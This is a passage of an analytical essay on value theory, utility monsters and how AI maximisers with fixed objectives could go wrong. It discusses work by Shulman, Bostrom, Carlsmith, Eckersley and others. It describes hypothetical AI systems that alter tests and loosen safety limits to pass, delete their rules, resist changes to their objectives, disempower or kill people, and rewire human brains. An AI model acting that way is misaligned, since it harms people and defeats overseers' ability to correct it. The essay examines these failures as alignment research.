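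Bargaining has the advantage of needing no common scale. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. If the maximiser counts crates instead of paperclips, every product changes by the same factor, so the same division still has the highest product. If nobody gets any steel without a deal, Nash's method gives the people 5 units each and the maximiser 50. Another standard method, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives everyone the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. Here it gives the people 3.33 units each and the maximiser 66.7, as maximin does.

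Both results depend on what happens without a deal. If the maximiser could seize 80 units by force, it would not settle for less. If it were locked up with nothing to offer, the people could keep everything they wanted without bargaining. Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable. Tomasik adds that animals, babies and future generations would matter only as far as people who have power now care about them. He would prefer to count everyone equally, but accepts that it is unclear what "equally" means without a common measure of utility.

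### Digital minds that benefit cheaply

Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" instead of "utility monster", which they find potentially offensive, for a being that is much better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Most of these don't require anyone's life to be millions of times better than ours, so Parfit's doubts about Nozick's monster don't apply to them. Parfit also noted that a large enough population could produce similar results.

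Some of the differences between humans and digital minds are in the resources they need. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds would also be free of disease and ageing, and virtual goods are usually cheaper than houses and cars.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans can. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance. Digital minds might also fare better than we do on objective-list theories, by having more or deeper friendships or by carrying out more elaborate projects without losing motivation.

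The best size for a mind is an open question. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind as it gets larger, total wellbeing would be highest with vast numbers of tiny minds, or with a few giant ones if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

On preference theories, minds that want very little would take the fewest resources to benefit. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. Suppose we could build a mind with only this preference from one unit of steel. It would score 1 as soon as it existed, whereas a unit of steel adds at most 0.2 to a person's score and 0.01 to the maximiser's. If it is good to create fulfilled desires, we should use all 100 units to build such minds. The paperclip maximiser would then get no steel, because scaling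 scores from 0 to 1 favours agents that are easy to satisfy.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse how much each individual gains with how many individuals there are. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more from resources than any human does, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds may greatly outnumber us. The objection is fair, and the 21 maximisers show the difference. Each gains much less from a unit of steel than a person does, and they outweigh the people only as a group.

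People who reject utilitarianism would face some of the same problems. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, a basic income. If the digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment will soon be too small for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this would require favouring humans over minds that matter at least as much, or limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce.

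Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth.

The compromise would be useless to our ten people if there were only 100 units of steel, since they would share a hundredth of a unit. With 500,000 units, their share would be 50, which is all they can use, and the maximiser would lose only one in every 10,000 paperclips. Both sides can do well because people can have enough, while the maximiser cares about the total, which such a small share barely reduces. Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be harder to maintain once digital minds greatly outnumbered humans.

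### Whether humans are already utility monsters

The LessWrong post *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people already accept a utility monster, because they treat other animals as though humans were one. When people plan a dam, for example, nobody adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. In the post's thought experiment, one creature has a highly developed brain, a million others have simpler minds, and everything anyone does is for the one creature. If this seems repugnant, the post argues, it should still seem repugnant with nine billion creatures of the first kind and nine thousand trillion of the second, which is similar to our own situation if we count ants and worms.

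This is a good challenge to anyone who rejects utilitarianism because of Nozick's monster but sees nothing wrong with how we treat squirrels. It doesn't show that utilitarians should accept the monster, because we might decide that we owe squirrels much more. The post points out that people who put humans far above worms should have the opposite worry, that utilitarianism might require us to let a human die to save enough worms.

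One commenter asked why he should care how much utility the monster gets, since his own utility function need not give its utility any weight. Another replied that the monster is an objection to utilitarianism as a theory of social morality, and makes no sense as an objection to a person having her own preferences. If someone really wanted to sacrifice everything to the monster, her own standards would permit it. A utilitarian can't avoid the objection this way, because her theory counts everyone's utility whether or not she cares about it.

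We can also defend putting humans first without claiming that we gain more than squirrels do. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than a human's even if those interests were no stronger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees and depends on a being's psychological capacities. On a view like his, a squirrel's pain could matter less than an equal pain in a human.

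Kagan thinks that a being with superhuman capacities could have a higher moral status than humans, though some philosophers believe that nothing can. If he is right, people who rank themselves above squirrels because they have more sophisticated minds might have to rank some machines above themselves. A paperclip maximiser could be one of those machines if it had the relevant capacities, and making paperclips on a large scale may take a very sophisticated mind.

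## What happens when a theory of value is given to a maximiser

So far we have mostly started with an objective, such as making paperclips, and asked whether it amounts to a theory of value. We can also start with a theory of value, such as hedonism, and imagine an extremely capable machine that maximises whatever the theory counts as good.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a thought experiment to examine what happens when a theory of value is given to a maximiser. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

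They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. It can achieve its goals by methods that no human would expect, and it follows only precise specifications, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine that was vastly better than humans at achieving its goals would be similar. They predict outcomes like these:

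| What the machine has to do | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure of any kind | It fills space with tiny digital minds, each repeating one extremely pleasant experience |
| Maximise human pleasure, defined by brain activity | It alters people's brains so that everything, or just lying still, feels as pleasant as possible |
| Maximise reward signals | It builds trillions of tiny minds and runs each one's signal up to the highest possible number |
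| Minimise human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
| Maximise the fulfilment of human desires | It rewires people to want only to lie on the ground |
| Obey a list of rules | It finds loopholes, or removes the rules |
| Follow principles learned from examples | It learns the wrong principles and applies them to situations nobody foresaw |

The second prediction relies on neuroscience. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A machine could add this gloss to everything people feel, or only to an experience that is easy to arrange.

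A machine built to maximise the satisfaction of desires would change what people want, as in Zinke's preference adjustment machine. This is partly because one person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict, whereas everyone could satisfy a desire to lie on the ground at the same time.

Rules don't help much either. If they are separate from the machine's goal, they are obstacles to it, and the machine could delete them or build another machine without them. If they are part of the goal, programmers have to define words like "harm" and "human", which is no easier than defining "pleasure".

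To show how learning from examples can fail, Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a program to recognise tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the program learned to recognise sunshine. The story may be a legend, but programs do make this kind of mistake.

All of these outcomes are educated guesses, and Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't show every moral theory would fail. They don't work through prioritarianism, virtue ethics or many others. They favour giving the machine idealised human values, similar to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. But their proposal is not yet precise enough to give to the genie, because it leaves open whose values to use, how to work out what those people would want, and whether the results would agree.

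### What a bad outcome counts against

Most people would be horrified by a universe full of tiny, blissful minds. The fault might lie in hedonism, in how the programmers defined pleasure, or in the decision to have a machine maximise it.

If the machine had built trillions of circuits that stored large numbers and felt nothing, a well-informed hedonist would say that the programmers had confused pleasure with a number, and the outcome would be no evidence against hedonism.

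If tiny minds really do feel intense pleasure, hedonism ranks a universe full of them far above ours. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such a universe to suggest that pleasure isn't all we value. The dislike is evidence against hedonism, but, as with Nozick's experience machine, people may be reacting to something else, such as the idea that everyone they know would be gone.

The objection that minimising suffering would mean killing everyone is older than the debate about AI. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised it in 1958 against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering. The objective in the table mentions only humans, so a negative utilitarian could complain that it leaves animals to suffer. If the programmers added animals to the objective, the machine would presumably kill them too.

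Sometimes an objective is harmless until something maximises it. A charity that counts only the number of meals it serves will probably do a lot of good, because its cooks also care whether the food is edible. A machine designed only to maximise that number might serve spoonfuls of sawdust, if the definition of a meal allowed it.

### When an omission is ruinous

Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b, and its objective counts only a. It will put all 100 units into a. How much this matters depends on how the two goods combine.

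| How good the outcome really is | Best possible result | The machine's result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100 | 100 | None |
| √a + √b | 14.1 | 10 | 29% |
| √(ab) | 50 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, a unit of a is worth as much as a unit of b, so ignoring b does no harm. In the second row, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. An even split is worth the most, about 14.1 (√50 + √50), but having only a is still worth 10. In the third row, each good is worthless without the other, as food is to someone with no water.

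Including b in the objective may not be enough. Suppose the objective is a + 0.99b, which gives the two goods almost equal weight. A unit of a still scores slightly more than a unit of b, so the machine again puts everything into a. If the true value is √(ab), the outcome has zero value because there is no b.

Suppose the programmers know that the goods multiply each other but badly misjudge their importance, and choose a^0.9 × b^0.1. The machine will put 90 units into a and 10 into b, for a true value of √900, or 30 out of a possible 50. A mistake about how goods combine can therefore do more damage than a mistake about how much each one matters.

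*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more general version of this problem. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine eventually can't increase one feature without reducing another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, so the state would not be final. They point out that this outcome need not be bad, and in the first row of the table it isn't.

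The total value depends heavily on how low b can fall. Suppose b can fall below zero, as when a factory poisons land instead of leaving it unused. Each unit of either good above zero adds 1 point, and each unit below zero subtracts 2. If the machine pushes b down to −d, it can raise a to 100 + d, and the total value is 100 + d − 2d, or 100 − d. Ignoring b did no harm when b could not fall below zero, but if b can fall to −1,000, the total is −900.

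Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which losses like this have no limit. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, the machine will drive value below any level we name, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to create these conditions. Their example is a website that recommends content based on advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement, but ignores content diversity and the community's wellbeing. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

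The theorem allows for omissions that do only limited damage. If the true value is √a + √b and neither good can fall below zero, the machine loses at most about 29 per cent of the best possible result.

### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, known as the fragility of value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that a future not shaped by human morals in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky thinks leaving out any one of several human values would be enough to cause this. Without boredom, for example, the future might consist of a single excellent experience repeated forever, and without a concern for consciousness, it might contain flourishing that nobody feels.

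The claim that value is fragile treats human values as being like √(ab), where losing one good makes the other worthless. A hedonist would disagree about boredom, because she thinks a repeated pleasure is as good the millionth time as the first. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such a future, or a life in experience machines. So we can't decide whether value is fragile without first deciding, at least partly, which theory of value is correct.

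Katja Grace, another writer on AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of getting values slightly wrong. Removing consciousness altogether is like setting b to zero, while most small mistakes might be more like giving b somewhat too little weight. Yudkowsky does sometimes make the broader claim that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began changing it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall quickly.

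Carlsmith reconstructs an argument for this broader claim, based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In familiar situations, a slightly wrong objective may rise and fall with true value. But a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the outcome with the highest score may be no better than a random arrangement of matter.

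Carlsmith says the argument's weak point is that we need to know when and why the connection breaks. He also observes that the argument isn't limited to machines. It would also require two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure to regard each other's ideal universe as nearly worthless.

Mathematicians have found cases where maximising an imperfect score works well and cases where it doesn't. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as true value plus an error and study outcomes with higher and higher scores. Maximising the score works well when, for example, value and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the variance of value is four times that of error. At very high scores, an extra 10 points then comes with roughly 8 more points of true value on average.

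In another of their cases, the error takes extreme values far more often than true value does, and large errors tend to go with low value. The expected true value then falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Similarly, if a few of the weakest students stole the answers to an exam, the best scores would all be theirs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also concludes that the main question is whether value or error is more prone to extremes, though the proofs cover only particular kinds of distribution. We have little idea which case applies to a definition of pleasure in a universe full of unfamiliar minds.

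Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about its designer's preferences. In one example, a program managing an electricity grid is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor triggers a protective shutdown, so the program loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests.

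An incompetent agent is much safer in their model. For example, a robot that moves at random will probably fall over. They also prove that a moderately capable agent can do better than a random one, even if its objective contains little information.

Marklund and his colleagues' basic theorem assumes that we can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as unrelated. If a short theory of value such as hedonism is correct, this assumption is false, because one formula determines how good every outcome is. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to maximising a correct short theory, if there is one, than to maximising an objective pieced together from examples. They could reply that human preferences are too complex for any short theory to capture.

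### Four plausible conditions that conflict

Even a perfectly clear objective may conflict with something we firmly believe. For this reason, computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense.

He relies on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved one from four conditions that seem plausible:

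- Quality: there is some population of equally happy people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Addition: it doesn't make things worse to benefit everyone who already exists and add other people whose lives are worth living.
- Equality: if some people are well off and a large enough number are badly off, it would be at least as good if everyone were equally well off at a level slightly above the bottom.
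- Dominance: of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than anyone in the other.

To see the conflict, suppose that a wellbeing of 100 is excellent and that lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

1. World A has 1,000 people at 100. Suppose this is the excellent population that the quality condition describes.
2. World B has the same people at 101, plus a million others at 1. By the addition condition, B is at least as good as A.
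3. World C has the same number of people as B, all at 2. If a million is a large enough number, C is at least as good as B by the equality condition.
4. World D also has this number of people, all at 3. By the dominance condition, D is better than C, and so better than A.
5. But by the quality condition, A is at least as good as D.

No objective function can satisfy all four conditions, because it would have to score D both higher than A and no higher than A. A function that adds up wellbeing gives A 100,000 points and D just over 3 million, so it violates the quality condition. A function that averages wellbeing gives A 100 points and B about 1.1, so it violates the addition condition.

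Eckersley argues that a machine can't avoid the problem by learning its objective from people. If their answers reflect all four conditions, any function fitted to those answers must violate at least one. Some philosophers accept violating a condition. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the view that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small one with excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree about it so deeply.

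That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out a correct objective. One of the four conditions may be false, and the function that violates it may be the right one.

### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley proposes giving machines objectives that include uncertainty. One method is to leave some comparisons unsettled, meaning that neither outcome is better and the two aren't equally good. At least two of the four comparisons here have to be unsettled. If the machine accepted that B is at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D better than C, it would follow that D is better than A, so the fourth comparison, between A and D, couldn't be left unsettled on its own.

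The other method is to give each comparison a probability. Any ranking of the four worlds must violate at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that the correct ranking violates each condition must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. Eckersley proves a similar result for longer cycles.

An uncertain machine would need a rule for when it can't tell which option is best. Eckersley suggests, for instance, that it could act only if one option is clearly more likely than the others to be best, and otherwise ask a human.

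He also conjectures that uncertainty would make machines more tolerant. He thinks a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. An uncertain agent would do so only if others probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and that exception may apply in too many cases. A machine that wasn't sure whether to make paperclips or staples would want all the steel in either case, and people who wanted steel for bicycles would threaten both goals.

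### How a paperclip maximiser resembles a utilitarian

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith observes that a paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since each wants to fill the universe with one favourite thing. If digital minds could turn energy into pleasure far more efficiently than human bodies do, as Shulman and Bostrom think they might, a hedonistic utilitarian would rather use the energy for digital minds. A consistent utilitarian with enough power would therefore have a reason to replace us all, as the maximiser would.

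A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser have very different goals. The utilitarian thinks people's pain is bad and would want the replacement to be painless, while the maximiser cares about pain only if it affects production. The utilitarian also thinks that everyone has reason to promote pleasure, but the maximiser needn't think that everyone has reason to make paperclips.

Carlsmith is more interested in how maximisers treat others who have different aims. He calls someone "nice" if she gives other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. A hedonist who maximises pleasure isn't nice in this sense, because she cares about your wish to go on living only to the extent that it affects the amount of pleasure. Preference utilitarians take niceness to an extreme by caring only about preferences. Carlsmith rejects their view because of its implications for possible people, paperclip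 maximisers and especially sadists.

He imagines a society like ours in which some people's main wish is to make paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their back gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors, even if we thought their hobby was pointless. A strict utilitarian would think their steel and time could have produced more happiness, and her theory would require her to take them if she could do so without bad side effects. In this respect she is more like the maximiser than like her tolerant neighbours.

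Tolerance also has limits. Suppose the paperclip lovers eventually acquire most of the galaxies through hard, honest work and turn them into paperclips without harming anyone. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though very different from killing people and taking their property. He wants us to care how good the future is and to accept limits on what we may do to people to improve it.

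We could try to put moral limits into an objective function by consequentializing them, which means counting violations as bad outcomes. But some limits no longer apply when enough is at stake. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but not to save a million. As Carlsmith points out, if a machine could fill galaxies with pleasure, the stakes might always be high enough to override such limits.

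### Standards of rightness and methods of deciding

A consequentialist may reply that this comparison misrepresents how consequentialists should live. In a 1984 article on alienation and consequentialism, Peter Railton distinguished the standard that makes acts right from the method people should use to decide what to do. He described a man called Juan, who flies to see his wife when she is unhappy, although the fare would do more good as a donation. Juan doesn't calculate the benefits of each visit, but he would try to change his way of life if he came to think it did less good than the alternatives. Railton thought a consequentialist could have good reason to be like Juan, since the world would probably be worse if people loved each other only when their calculations favoured it.

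On this view, consequentialism can be true even if people who constantly try to maximise the good produce bad results. Carlsmith mentions several consequentialist reasons for following rules instead: we are biased, we can't think of everything, and it is sometimes better to settle on a policy than to consider each case separately.

These reasons are weaker for a machine that can maximise. If it could accurately predict the effects of each lie, including the effects on trust, it would gain little from a general rule against lying. It would follow the rule only when that was useful. It might still need people's trust to make agreements with them, but only as long as they had something to offer or could harm it.

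Railton's distinction is more useful to the people who build the machine. Choosing its objective is also an act, which a consequentialist should judge by its results. She might believe that total pleasure is the only good and still refuse to tell a machine to maximise it, because she expects the programmers to define pleasure badly. Her theory would then imply, without inconsistency, that it should not be used as the machine's objective.

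This reply doesn't help if the programmers define pleasure correctly and the machine replaces us with blissful minds, because hedonistic utilitarianism implies that this outcome is excellent. A utilitarian who dislikes the outcome has to change her theory, not just her way of making decisions.

### More goods, or lower targets

She could include more goods, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. How much this helps depends, again, on how the goods combine. Suppose there are ten goods, the machine has 100 units to divide between them, and its objective leaves out one, which therefore gets nothing. If true value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best possible result is 31.6 and the machine achieves 30, a loss of only 5 per cent. But if true value is the product of the ten amounts, the machine achieves zero. Someone who thinks human values combine this way needs a complete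 list of goods before she gives the machine its objective.

One alternative to maximising is satisficing. In the 1980s Michael Slote defended satisficing consequentialism, on which an act can be right if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one is available. A common objection is that this seems to permit saving nine people when one could have saved ten without any extra sacrifice. Satisficing therefore looks doubtful as an account of right and wrong, but it could still be a sensible instruction for a machine whose objective might be mistaken.

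Suppose the machine in the earlier example, with two goods whose true value is √(ab), is told to produce at least 60 units of a. If it picks an amount from 60 to 100 at random and puts the rest into b, the average true value is about 37 out of a possible 50, compared with zero for a machine that maximises a. Jessica Taylor proposed a related method in 2016, in which a machine picks at random from the better options in some ordinary range of actions.

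The benefit comes from the random choice, not the target. A machine that maximised its chance of reaching 60 might put everything into a, in case something went wrong. Similarly, Bostrom worried that a machine built to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop checking its count. Eckersley thinks programmers could probably prevent this by rounding the machine's estimate of its chance of success, or by penalising it slightly for using extra resources. But a machine that only has to reach a target might also build a maximiser to do the job, since the target doesn't rule this out.

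### Moral uncertainty and changing objectives

A consequentialist who isn't sure which theory of value is correct could tell the machine to weight several by how likely they are. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that we should maximise average wellbeing and 10 per cent confident that we should maximise the total. If the machine multiplies each theory's score by her confidence in that theory and adds the results, world A, with its 1,000 excellent lives, gets 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 100, or 10,090 points. World D, with about a million lives barely worth living, gets about 300,300. The machine chooses D, although its designer is 90 per cent confident that A is better.

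This happens because totals grow with the population and averages don't. Eckersley warns that weights which seem sensible today might stop working if technology allowed a much larger population. We could rescale the two theories, but we would then face the same choice between scales as when we compared the maximiser with ten people. Any combination of the theories that gives each outcome one number is still an objective function, so Arrhenius's theorem applies to it.

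People could also change the objective as they learn from the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the machine doesn't waste resources and people keep choosing the features that matter most at the time. They also consider a machine that leaves every omitted feature as it is. Suppose a is 20, b is 60 and 20 units of resources are unused. A machine that maximises a without changing b will raise a to 40, and the true value, √(ab), will rise from about 35 to 49. In their model, people can reach the best possible outcome by combining this restriction with regular changes to the objective.

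Regularly changing the machine's objective helps only if people notice problems before the machine has changed the world too much, and if it doesn't stop them from making the changes. A single-minded maximiser would try to stop them, for the reason Bostrom gave.
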